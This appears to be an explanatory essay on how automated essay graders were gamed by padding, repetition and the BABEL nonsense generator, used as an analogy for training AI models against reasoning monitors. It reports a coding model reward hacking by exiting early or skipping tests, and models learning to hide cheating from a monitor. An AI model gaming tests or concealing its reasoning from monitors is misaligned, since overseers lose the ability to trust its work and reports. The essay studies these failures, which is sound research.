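# What gamed automated essay graders predict about optimizing models against reasoning monitors

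## How do machines grade essays, and what does a reasoning monitor do?

Automated essay scoring software gives an essay a score meant to match the one a trained human rater would give. Testing companies adopted it because human grading is slow and expensive. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that in 2012 more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, and wrote two essays each, for a total of over 1.3 million. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind the GRE, has used a scoring engine called e-rater since 1999.

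Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A reasoning monitor, usually another language model, reads that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on the task. Essay graders and reasoning monitors both score or judge something nobody can measure directly, and in both cases the writer may gain from a favourable result. Students, critics and researchers have been trying to fool essay graders for about 25 years. Experiments that train AI models against monitors are much newer, so the history of essay grading may give some warning of their results.

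### Trins and proxes

Project Essay Grade, the first essay-scoring engine, began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and produced its first published results in 1966. Its developer, Ellis Page, distinguished two kinds of variable in the 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of a writer's word choice. A "prox" is something the computer can measure that approximates the trin or merely correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words, which the program found by checking each word against a list of common ones. People in testing now call a prox a "proxy", and they call the quality a test is meant to measure its "construct", which here is writing ability.

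The first trial used 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12 of one American high school. At least four teachers judged each essay independently. Clerks typed the essays onto punch cards, and the program measured 30 proxies in each, such as the number of commas and spelling errors. Some proxies matched the teachers' judgments surprisingly well. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, average word length had a correlation of .51 with those judgments, and the number of words .32. The correlation was negative for common words, at −.48, and for spelling errors, at only −.21, while parentheses had almost no relation to the judgments. A weighted combination of all 30 proxies had a correlation of .71.

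Page then applied weights fitted on 138 essays to 138 others. He printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the program, under the title "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations between pairs of judges range from .44 to .61, and readers could not tell from them which judge was the program. Yet the program largely ignored word order, so shuffling the words within each sentence would have left the score about the same. Page openly said that the aim at that stage was to simulate the human grade "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced."

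Nearly thirty years later, Page, the program's developer, was still content to rely on proxes. Education Week (1995) reported on a trial that used 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing exam, 1,014 of them to tune the program, and quoted Page's view that "the proxes do a good job." They did do a good job on these essays, whose writers were not trying to score well on the proxes.

### One essay through e-rater

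*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes an engine with ten features and includes a student essay that makes a convenient test case. The writer, who grew up in Korea, argues that people should choose their own careers rather than follow their parents' wishes.

To find errors, ETS's software learned from a large body of edited text how often particular words and parts of speech appear next to each other, and it flags pairs that are much rarer than expected. This method can catch slips like the student's "he/she have succeed". The engine counts errors of grammar, usage, mechanics (mostly spelling and punctuation) and style, adds one to each count, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Adding one makes the statistics easier to handle, since many essays have no errors of a given type, but it also gives the longer of two error-free essays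 a lower error rate.

To assess structure, a second program, trained on essays that people had annotated, labels each stretch of the text as introductory material, thesis, main point, support, conclusion or irrelevant. The organization feature compares the result with a minimal five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. A fourth main point earns nothing extra. According to its printed labels, the student's essay has two main points and one piece of support, so it falls three elements short. The development feature is the average length of these elements, so a long stretch of support counts as more developed than a short one, whatever it contains.

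One feature measures how rare the essay's words are, using a published frequency index, and another measures their average length in letters. The last two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of human-graded essays on the same topic. The engine makes a list of word weights for the essay and another for the pooled essays at each score level. A word gets more weight if the essay uses it often and less if many of the training essays contain it. One feature records which score level the essay's vocabulary most resembles, and the other records how closely it resembles the vocabulary of the highest-scoring essays.

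That leaves ten numbers. The engine puts them on a common scale, takes a weighted average and stretches or shifts the result to fit the grading scale. Since all of these steps only multiply by fixed numbers or add them, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

score = b + Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The weights usually come from regression, which chooses them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and human scores over a set of graded essays. Attali and Burstein also let experts set weights by hand and found that these did about as well. In their regression models, organization and development had the most weight, while the two features tied to the topic's vocabulary accounted for 15% on average.

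The engine outputs a decimal, which ETS can round to a whole grade. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) explain in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* that on the GRE, ETS uses the rounded number only as a check score, to decide whether a second human should read the essay. By then the engine had 11 features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a sum gives average word length a weight of 0.4 points per letter. A writer who swaps in longer words until the average rises from 4.5 letters to 5 gains 0.2 points, whether the new words improve the argument or weaken it, provided no other feature drops. More features leave less room for this, and ETS has kept adding them. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a 2016 version of e-rater that also measures discourse coherence, overall grammaticality and the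 use of source material. E-rater also has advisories, which flag essays whose scores may be unreliable. The advisory in the paper's title targets BABEL, a program that writes fluent nonsense to fool graders.

ETS says on its page *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?* that the engine "doesn't have the ability to read," but that its features are often more reliable than human raters. Zhang, who worked in ETS's research division, wrote that scoring engines of the time could not directly assess argumentation, critical thinking, creativity or awareness of an audience. They also largely could not check whether a claim was true.

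The other main engines are Project Essay Grade, the Intelligent Essay Assessor and IntelliMetric. The Intelligent Essay Assessor relies on a statistical summary of how words relate across documents, and IntelliMetric uses hundreds of undisclosed features. Since the 2010s, researchers have largely moved from hand-built features to neural networks that learn their own, and lately to large language models that grade with few or no examples (Uto, 2026, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*). The target has remained the human score.

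### Measuring agreement

Developers judge an engine mainly by how well its scores agree with human scores, since those are the target. Correlation is the simpler of the two usual statistics. It is high when the machine gives higher scores to the essays that humans score higher, but it doesn't show whether the machine's scores are too high or too low overall.

The second statistic, quadratic weighted kappa, does take that into account. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena start from plain kappa, (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of essays on which two raters agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The quadratic version gives partial credit for near misses. With n possible grades, the credit for a pair of grades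 i and j is 1 − ((i − j)/(n − 1))². On a six-point scale, the credit is 0.96 for a miss by one point, 0.84 for a miss by two, and 0 for a 1 against a 6.

Kappa and correlation are close relatives. Uto uses the approximation

κ ≈ r × 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

where r is the correlation, m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of machine and human, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The fraction equals 1 only when both averages and both spreads match. Take a machine that grades every essay exactly one point above the human, with a standard deviation of one point for each. The correlation is a perfect 1, but kappa is only about 0.67.

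A common rule accepts a scoring engine when its kappa or correlation with human scores reaches .70. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces the rule to a 2012 framework. The reasoning is that .70 squared is about one half, so the machine's scores account for roughly half of the variation in the human ones. That is a fairly modest requirement, and kappa also depends on how widely the grades are spread. In a toy example from Doewes and colleagues, one rater gives three essays the grades 1, 2, 3 and another gives 2, 1, 3, for a kappa of 0.50. If both raters change the top grade from 3 to 4, kappa rises to 0.78, although they still agree and disagree on the same essays. The wider spread increases the disagreement expected by chance, so the same two disagreements lower kappa less. Kappa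 has nonetheless been the field's standard for over two decades, which *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (2026) criticizes.

Vendors also check whether their engine agrees with a human rater as closely as a second human does. A machine can agree more closely. Attali and Burstein held that this was impossible, but ETS now reports on its page *e-rater® Scoring Engine* that e-rater has done it on essay tasks from the GRE and from TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. Uto's algebra helps explain how. Every human grade contains some random error, so a comparison of two humans includes error from both, while a machine that predicts the average grade can have less. In one of Uto's simulations, with noisy raters on a scale from 0 to 10, two raters reached a kappa of .68 with each other, while a perfect grader reached .89 against their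 average, so a machine could beat the human figure and still be well short of perfect.

### Rewards, reasoning and monitors

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described a model trained at OpenAI on programming tasks, where the reward depended on passing automatic tests. The tests were a proxy for working software, and the model found two ways to pass them without writing software that worked. It exited the program before all the tests had run, or it raised an exception that made the system skip them. Both tricks spread to nearly every training environment until staff patched the bugs. AI researchers call this reward hacking.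 The term in essay scoring is gaming, which means raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer. Reinforcement learning favours whatever chains lead to high reward, and because models first learn from human writing, useful reasoning tends to come out in ordinary language. This text can describe cheating openly. In one example from Baker and colleagues, the model wrote that a genuine solution would be hard and that the tests checked only one function, then considered a "fudge" that would make the function always return true. Baker and colleagues claim only that a chain of thought contains enough to be useful, and it is an open question whether it contains everything that leads to the answer.

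A reasoning monitor is meant to exploit that frankness. OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than the one it monitored, and instructed it to look for cheating on the tests. It caught 95% of the cases of the two tricks when it could read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions, and 60% when it saw only actions and final outputs. The researchers knew the right answers because a simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so we can infer little from these figures about tricks that nobody noticed.

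A hallucination monitor does a similar job for facts. It estimates how likely an answer or sentence is to contain a hallucination, which is a statement that a model presents as true although it is false or unsupported. The monitor may compare the statement with documents or look for patterns in the model's internal activity that suggest hallucination. Either method can miss false statements.

How much a monitor's mistakes matter depends on how its verdicts are used. During OpenAI's main training run, the monitor flagged suspicious attempts, people investigated them and fixed the environment, and the verdicts did not affect the model's reward. In separate experiments with a less advanced model, Baker and colleagues trained against the monitor, meaning that they made its verdict part of the reward. Any change in the reasoning that makes the monitor less likely to flag it then increases the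 reward. One such change is to keep cheating without mentioning it, which is called obfuscation. Even when the verdict is kept out of the reward, training could drift towards exploiting the bugs the monitor misses if staff fix only the ones it detects. The researchers raise this concern themselves, though they had seen no evidence of it.

Essay engines face the same change of circumstances. Their regressions are fitted to essays by people trying to write well, so they identify the features that go with good writing in that group, but provide no information about people trying to raise those features. Baker and colleagues recall that the government of Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902, and people began to farm rats. Until then, tails had presumably been a decent measure of dead rats. What happens to an essay score, or to a monitor's verdict, once someone optimizes for it?

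## Does agreement with human graders show that a machine measures writing?

Knowing what an essay score measures when nobody is gaming it helps us understand what gaming does to it. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Testing companies have defended their automated graders as valid mainly by citing how closely the scores agree with those of human graders. Critics reply that a machine can match human graders without measuring writing at all.

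### Agreement on good-faith essays

Some of the best figures for automated graders come from the GRE. Its issue task asks for the writer's own position on a general question, and its argument task asks for a critique of someone else's reasoning. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, drew up to 3,000 essays for each of 113 issue prompts and 139 argument prompts, all graded by at least two human raters. On the issue task, scores from the automated grader e-rater correlated with the first rater's at .79, compared with .74 for the second rater's. E-rater's correlation was also higher on TOEFL essays, at .76 to the second rater's .70. On the argument task, where a human grade depends more on the specific points a writer makes, the second rater's correlation was higher, at .79 to e-rater's .76.

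These figures are for a "generic" version of e-rater. For each prompt, the researchers fitted the weights only to essays on all the other prompts, which makes the result more impressive. But the GRE essays date from September 2006 to September 2007, and ETS only began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008, so the test takers had no reason to write for a machine.

### The 2012 vendor comparison

A comparison that Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner presented in 2012 got far more publicity. Nine vendors, including ETS and Pearson, ran their engines on pupils' writing from six US states' exams, in a competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. The test sets held 4,343 papers. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to human ones, and a press release from the University of Akron, where Shermis was then a dean, announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy." *State-Of-The-Art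 Automated Essay Scoring* (Shermis, 2014) later reported that the engines did well on five of seven measures and came close to human raters on the other two.

Les Perelman of MIT, in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), urged the two to consider a retraction. Perelman points out that four of the eight sets tested reading rather than writing. In one of them, pupils read about a plan to let airships dock at the Empire State Building and then described the obstacles. The graders had a list of correct answers, such as flammable gases and violent air currents, and judged only whether the pupil had understood the text. Perelman last took a programming class in 1967 but felt fairly confident of being able to write a program that would score these answers well just by counting key phrases, which would not be a measure of writing.

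Perelman's main statistical objection is that Shermis and Hamner compared the two human raters with each other but compared each machine with the "resolved" score, the official grade that a state derived from the raters' scores. In four essay sets, the resolved score was the higher of the two raters' scores. An engine fitted to such grades can learn to round up borderline essays, while a human rater has no way of knowing that rounding up makes a match with the resolved score more likely. In three other sets, the resolved score combined the raters' scores, and a combined score contains less random error than a single rater's.

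Only one set allowed an even comparison between the engines and a human rater, because its official grade was the first rater's score. The pupils had written an ordinary argumentative essay, which the raters gave one grade for ideas, organization and style and another for grammar and spelling. For ideas, organization and style, the second rater's agreement with the first was a quadratic weighted kappa of .80, while the nine engines ranged from .62 to .74.

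Another complaint is that Shermis and Hamner reported 405 machine figures and no significance tests, so some engines could have looked good by luck. Shermis told a reporter that major vendors had made it a condition that there be no such tests. Luck could produce one outstanding engine, but it doesn't convincingly explain why the median engine had a higher kappa than the human pair in five of the nine comparisons. In all five, the official grade was either the higher of two scores or a combination of them, so the uneven standard of comparison probably explains more than luck does.

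The 2012 comparison therefore can't establish that machines grade as well as people. The GRE result is more reliable. Attali and colleagues compared e-rater and the second human with the same first rater, and on the issue task e-rater still agreed with that rater more closely than the second human did. The close agreement is real in this case, but the reason for it is still disputed.

### What do the machine and the raters have in common?

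Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, warned that high agreement might come from "the sharing of largely irrelevant variation." They thought essay length might have produced such agreement with early engines, because raters tend to give longer essays higher grades and some engines relied heavily on length.

Attali and Burstein, who described the ten-feature e-rater, conceded that a program that only counts words would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, though they added that such a program is clearly not valid. Perelman quotes this concession in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* and argues that e-rater is not very different. Its organization feature counts an essay's parts and its development feature measures their average length,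 so multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the essay. When Attali and colleagues fitted the engine to GRE issue essays, organization received 30% of the weight and development 28%. According to Perelman, two ETS researchers found that they could replace both features with a word count.

Perelman also collected figures on how well essay length predicts human grades. Length accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in grades for essays written in 25 minutes, a correlation of about .63 to .77. The share drops to about 20% when writers have an hour and to 10% or less when they have 72 hours. In a set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it was 1.7%. Perelman concludes that length matters so much only because the tests make people write quickly about something they have hardly thought about.

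Part of the decline may come from word limits, which keep most essays close to the same length, and a quantity that barely varies can't predict much. The slower assignments also had different writers and subjects. But whatever caused the decline, the figure for 25-minute essays is a problem for the engines because it concerns human grades. An engine fitted to those grades will give length a lot of weight, whether the raters were impressed by the words themselves or by ideas that took many words to develop. Powers and colleagues left open whether length came from the development of cogent ideas or was "extraneous palaver."

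If the human grades measure writing poorly, a better scoring engine won't help. Condon (2013) takes roughly this view in *Large-Scale Assessment, Locally-Developed Measures, and Automated Scoring of Essays*. Condon thinks large commercial tests cover too little of writing ability to be useful in admissions, placement or teaching, and would replace them with assessments that individual institutions develop and run.

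An experiment on content raises similar doubts about the human grades. Attali and colleagues compared e-rater with and without the two features tied to the topic's vocabulary. Adding these features raised the correlation with human scores from .79 to .80 on the issue task, from .76 to .77 on TOEFL and from .76 to .79 on the argument task. They concluded that content is not important in how people score such essays.

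Raters believe that an essay's content matters to its grade. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) asked raters how much various aspects of an essay should count, and on average they gave the analysis of the topic a weight of about 30%. In an earlier study by Brian Huot, raters thought aloud as they graded, and most of their comments concerned content and organization. Attali and colleagues reply that what raters perceive need not match what predicts their grades.

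That is true, but the experiment can't settle the matter, because the two vocabulary features only compare lists of words. A sound argument and a foolish one about the same topic may have nearly the same vocabulary. Raters may also care a great deal about content, and writers with good ideas may tend to write longer, better organized essays. The features for length and structure would then predict most of the raters' judgment of content, leaving little for the vocabulary features to add. Such an engine would give most honest writers the right score without measuring the content that raters rewarded.

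Ben-Simon and Bennett think it matters how a machine arrives at a score, even when the score is right, partly because the features that best predict raters' scores may make little sense to people who teach writing. The risk of gaming is a more practical reason to care. If the engine relies on length because length usually accompanies good ideas, a writer can raise the score by writing a longer essay without good ideas.

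### Fluency as a part of writing

In *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views of the Writing Construct* (2013), ETS researcher Paul Deane defends the engines without claiming that they understand essays. He argues that fluency and accuracy are part of writing ability, so an engine that measures them measures part of that ability directly. People who produce text easily also tend to deal better with complex issues, which would explain why machine and human scores agree so well.

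A plausible mechanism is that writing is mentally demanding. In a later research note, Deane describes learning to write well as largely learning to manage the process, using planning and revision to keep the demands bearable. A student who struggles with every sentence presumably has little attention left for the argument.

This defence is better than agreement alone because it gives a reason for the agreement, but it also concedes a good deal. Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What automated analyses of corpora can tell us about students' writing skills*, say that understanding student writing may require looking beyond the finished essay to how the student composed it. Perelman, who sees writing as above all a rhetorical act that transfers information, feelings and opinions from one mind to another, would want more than that. The two sides disagree about how much of the construct fluency covers,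 but both could accept that the engines measure fluency and accuracy fairly directly and reasoning only by association.

Deane's argument gives a reason to expect fluency and thought to go together in people who compose their own essays under ordinary conditions, but no reason to expect this of somebody who memorizes three fluent paragraphs the night before the exam.

### Checks outside the test

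Comparing human and machine scores with other evidence about students' writing avoids the question of whether the human grades are right. Powers and colleagues did this with data from prospective graduate students at 26 American colleges. The students wrote GRE essays at a test centre, handed in two pieces of writing from their courses, and reported their grades and their achievements as writers. The correlations below use data from 721 to 890 students who each wrote one issue essay and one argument essay.

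| Evidence from outside the test | Two human raters | One human rater | E-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, trained readers' grades | .38 | .31 | .24 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | .34 | .29 | .27 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with peers | .29 | .24 | .17 |
| Coursework, professors' grades | .16 | .13 | .12 |
| Writing achievements, such as publications | .07 | .06 | .09 |

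These correlations are all low, partly because the outside evidence is unreliable. The two pieces of coursework had an estimated reliability of .57, so even a perfect test would correlate with them at only about .75, the square root of .57. Dividing the observed correlations by .75 gives corrected values of about .50 for two raters, .41 for one and .32 for e-rater. So e-rater's scores contained some information about how well people write outside the exam, but less than a single human's scores.

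The comparison somewhat favours the human raters, because trained essay readers also graded the coursework and may have shared tastes with the raters of the test essays. Measured against the professors' own grades for the same coursework, e-rater trails a single rater by only .01. It is hard to say which grades are the better guide, because a professor knows the assignment and the subject, but different professors mark by different standards.

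Powers and colleagues defended e-rater's performance by noting that they had only 101 to 149 essays for each prompt, while ETS normally wanted at least 250 to fit the engine. E-rater also gave fewer very high and very low scores than the raters did, and the researchers expected that stretching its scores to the human range would narrow the gap. The shortage of data is a reasonable excuse. The narrow range is a weaker one, because multiplying all scores by the same number leaves every correlation unchanged. Stretching could help only by recovering detail lost when e-rater rounded its scores to whole grades.

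Later versions did better. On GRE issue essays, Attali and colleagues found that e-rater's scores correlated .53 with scores on the exam's verbal section, .65 with the score on the writer's argument essay and .18 with grades in the writer's major. For a single human rater's scores, the correlations were .51, .60 and .15. *Automated scoring in context* (2013), a study of students at an American university, reports that machine scores correlated "at acceptable levels" with other measures of writing.

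If e-rater were just a human rater with less random error, all its correlations should be higher than the human rater's by about the same factor. Three of them were between 4 and 20% higher, but the correlation between issue scores and the GRE's mathematics section was twice as high, at .14 for e-rater and .07 for the human rater. Both numbers are small, yet less random error can't account for the difference. E-rater must respond to something in the essays, perhaps tidiness or the amount written, that goes with mathematical skill and matters less to human raters.

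### What the acceptance thresholds can miss

ETS checks more than one correlation before it accepts an engine. Wendler and Bridgeman describe the tests that e-rater had to pass before ETS used it on the GRE. Its correlation and kappa with human scores should both be at least .70, the usual threshold. Neither should be more than .10 below the agreement between two humans, so an engine just above .70 would fail on a task where people agree at .85. The average machine score should also be within .15 standard deviations of the average human score.

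E-rater did not always meet these rules. In trials on a pool of more than 750,000 essays, its generic version missed the .70 mark on 13 of the 139 argument prompts, fell too far below human agreement on 17, and got the average wrong by too much on 37. ETS's researchers also compared the features with the grading criteria, looked at outside measures such as college grades, and set a tighter limit for particular groups of test takers. The tighter limit revealed gaps wide enough that ETS used e-rater only for check scores.

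But the three numerical thresholds describe a whole population of essays, and gaming can leave a population's statistics almost intact. Take a toy example with invented numbers. Quality varies among writers with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The correlation between proxy and quality is then

r = 1 / √(1² + 0.6²) = .86

Now the writers discover that padding raises the proxy. Suppose that the amount of padding differs from writer to writer with a standard deviation of 2 and has nothing to do with quality. It then works like additional noise:

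r = 1 / √(1² + 0.6² + 2²) = .43

An engine that relied on this proxy would fail the .70 threshold at once, provided that somebody checked it on the new essays.

If everyone pads by the same amount, however, the correlation stays at .86, because adding the same constant to every writer's proxy raises the mean but leaves their relative positions unchanged. A correlation alone therefore can't distinguish a test that nobody games from one that everybody games equally.

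The threshold for averages should catch uniform padding, because padding would move the machine's average away from the human one. But this works only if people grade a fresh sample of padded essays and aren't impressed by the padding, and the evidence on length gives some reason to think they might be. Refitting the engine can also hide the shift. In the prompt-specific versions of e-rater, ETS chooses the constant in the scoring formula so that the average machine score equals the average human score. A refit on padded essays would therefore make the averages match again. A writer who refused to pad would then get a lower score than an equally good writer who padded.

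A few writers who pad heavily are even harder to detect. Suppose that one writer in fifty pads by 2 units and the rest do not pad. Suppose also that human raters ignore padding and agree with each other at .74, as they did on the GRE issue task. The machine's correlation with a human rater falls from .74 to .72, and its average score rises by 0.04 units. The machine still passes all three numerical tests, yet each writer who pads gains as much as an honest writer would by writing two standard deviations better.

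The thresholds check, as ETS designed them to, whether the engine can substitute for a human rater on the essays in the sample. They show very little about the score a writer could get by trying to exploit the engine. Measuring that requires people to try, as ETS invited writing experts to do for a study it published in 2001.

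## How badly did essay graders fail when people set out to fool them?

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked people to trick e-rater into giving essays undeserved scores. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. ETS told them how e-rater worked in general, which techniques it used and which cue words it looked for. Each writer was asked to write two essays on each of two GRE prompts, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Many wrote fewer, so the study collected only 63 essays. Two trained readers graded them on the GRE's 1 to 6 scale without knowing what any particular writer had tried to do.

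According to Wendler and Bridgeman's summary of the results, the writers predicted an undeserved high score for 30 essays, and e-rater scored 26 of them above the average of the two readers' grades. Predictions of an undeserved low score came true for only 10 of 24 essays. The other nine essays had no prediction.

The figure of 26 out of 30 somewhat overstates how badly e-rater was fooled. A gap of half a point counted as a success, and six of the 26 gaps were only that large. E-rater also gave few extreme scores at the time, so an essay that deserved a 1 would probably have scored higher even without any trick. But the gap was at least one point in 20 of the 30 cases, including eight where it was at least two points and three where it was at least three.

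The largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers' scores came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times, or that repeated one paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences in a different order. Some writers also fooled e-rater with faulty logic or rambling, as long as they used relevant words and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, reports that some essays got a 6 from e-rater and very low grades from the readers because they borrowed key phrases from the prompt and agreed with it instead of analyzing it, as the task required.

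People didn't need a briefing from ETS to fool its grader with repetition. FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* describes a Virginia schoolboy who tried out his school's new ETS scoring system. His opening paragraph was one sentence, "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked," repeated over and over, and the essay got a 4, the highest score available. This is a single anecdote from a group that campaigns against standardized testing, but it agrees with what the experts found.

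Getting an undeserved low score was harder. According to NCTE, the essays that did so had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. An engine that looks for cue words will miss a transition that has none. But a good essay usually also has correct grammar, relevant vocabulary and a decent length, which a writer can't easily remove without making the essay worse. The best approach may have been to write something good and short. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, recalls that Shermis, a supporter of automated scoring, once ran the 271 words of the Gettysburg Address through several early engines and got only 2s and 3s. These low scores are not entirely unfair, since Lincoln was not answering an exam prompt.

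Over all 63 essays, e-rater's scores correlated .42 with the first reader's grades and .37 with the second's, while the two readers' grades correlated .82 with each other. In the same team's study of ordinary essays by prospective graduate students, e-rater came within one point of a human rater 93% of the time, and two humans came within one point of each other 99% of the time. On the trick essays, those rates fell to 65% for e-rater and 92% for the humans.

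These numbers don't predict what would happen in an exam, because many of the writers were trying to lower their scores, which no test taker would do. Mixing inflated and deflated scores lowers a correlation more than inflation alone. Powers and colleagues concluded more narrowly that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

### BABEL

Supporters of automated scoring could reply that the people who beat e-rater were mostly experts. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman calls it a long-used mantra that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. He decided to test this by replacing the expert with another computer, which was less intelligent than any student.

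In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. They built it over four weeks of weekly meetings, working largely from the description of e-rater's features that Attali and Burstein published in 2006. The user types one to three keywords, and BABEL produces meaningless sentences that are more or less grammatical and full of long and rare words. The sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration" comes from an essay on theatre and money that received a 6.

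BABEL's essays got high scores from all four engines the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric, and an engine MIT had developed for the online-course provider edX. Pearson had refused Perelman access to its Intelligent Essay Assessor in 2012 because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work," so we don't know how it would have scored BABEL's essays.

The detailed figures come from ScoreItNow, a website where people paid to practise the GRE's two writing tasks and e-rater scored their essays. BABEL normally writes about 500 words. For longer essays, the team generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. Perelman lists the length and score of each essay, and sorting the 38 scored essays by length gives a clear pattern:

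| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

None of the 38 essays scored below 4, and 16 got the maximum. The average score rose from 4 in the shortest group to about 5.7 in the longest. BABEL's essays are meaningless at any length, so the extra points must have come from the extra words. But another essay, at 1,071 words, got a 0 and an advisory that it was too long for accurate scoring.

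For some of the top-scoring essays, the site's feedback said that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue." This is presumably stock wording for a 6, but a student who paid for practice would have taken it as a comment on their essay.

Thirty-eight essays submitted by a declared opponent of the technology are not much evidence on their own, but ETS supplied far more. Cahill and colleagues randomly chose 100 prompts from five writing tasks on tests for graduate school, teacher training and English proficiency. They picked keywords for each prompt by hand and had BABEL write about a thousand essays per prompt, more than 100,000 in all. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5, and none set off an advisory. The researchers accept that these scores are far higher than a human would give.

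The two sets of results agree quite well. The practice site had also given 4s to BABEL essays of around 500 words, and Perelman thinks ETS's scores would almost certainly have been higher if its researchers had doubled the length, as the BABEL team did. The 2016 version was stricter with some of the tasks. The tests leave little doubt about how the engine behaved on its own, but a person also grades every essay on the real GRE, so no test taker could have counted on a 6 for a BABEL essay.

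### One word in twenty

In the year BABEL appeared, ETS researchers published a test of a much milder attack. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) used a program to replace up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. The randomly chosen words were meant to imitate the substitutions of a student who memorizes a personal list and uses it during the exam. Cahill and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of the essays kept the same score.

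Perelman objects that 5% is very little, only ten words in a 200-word essay. Rough arithmetic supports his objection. If each new word is four letters longer than the one it replaces, changing 5% of the words raises the average word length by 0.2 letters. At 0.4 points per letter, the invented weight from the earlier example, the score rises by 0.08 points. If scores before rounding are spread evenly between whole grades, this lifts only about 8% of essays to the next grade, and the other 92% appear unaffected.

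If 10 to 20% of the rounded scores changed, and nearly all of the changes were increases, then replacing one word in twenty probably raised the average score by about 0.1 to 0.2 points before rounding. In a weighted sum, five times as many substitutions should bring roughly five times the gain, or half a point to a full point. The student might lose some of that gain, because a clumsy synonym can produce the odd word pairs that e-rater counts as errors.

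One of e-rater's features may have made small changes look more harmless than they are. ETS's label for its measure of vocabulary sophistication suggests that the measure uses the median word frequency, the middle value when the words are ordered by frequency. The median shifts little when 5% of the words change, but a lot when most of them do.

So the two experiments are compatible. Bejar and colleagues changed very few words in essays that made sense, while BABEL's essays were nonsense throughout. An essay by a student with a memorized word list would fall somewhere in between, a range neither experiment covers. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that it isn't clear whether an essay with only a fraction of BABEL's nonsense would fool an engine as successfully.

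### Measuring susceptibility

The tests so far each depended on somebody having an idea for a trick. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, wanted a routine procedure that a vendor could apply before an engine goes into use. The procedure starts with a set of real answers and their scores. A program then applies a trick to every answer, for example by pasting in a second copy of the text, and the engine scores the altered answers. The measure of susceptibility is the average rise in the score:

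Γ = (1/N) Σ [Score(T(Rᵢ)) − Score(Rᵢ)]

Here Rᵢ is the i-th answer, N is the number of answers, and T(Rᵢ) is the same answer after the trick. The method needs no human graders because adding a second copy of an answer doesn't improve it, so any rise in score is undeserved. To find an engine's worst weakness, the program tries the tricks in all combinations and strengths and reports the largest value of Γ.

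Higgins and Heilman demonstrated this on open-source engines that grade short answers. These engines look for the right content, so the results don't carry over directly to essays. *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines to gaming* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent on the method, gives figures for three engines and ten prompts. A program added up to two extra copies of the answer, up to 30 words from the prompt, and up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. Three settings for copies, three for prompt words and six for academic words produced 54 versions of each answer, including the original.

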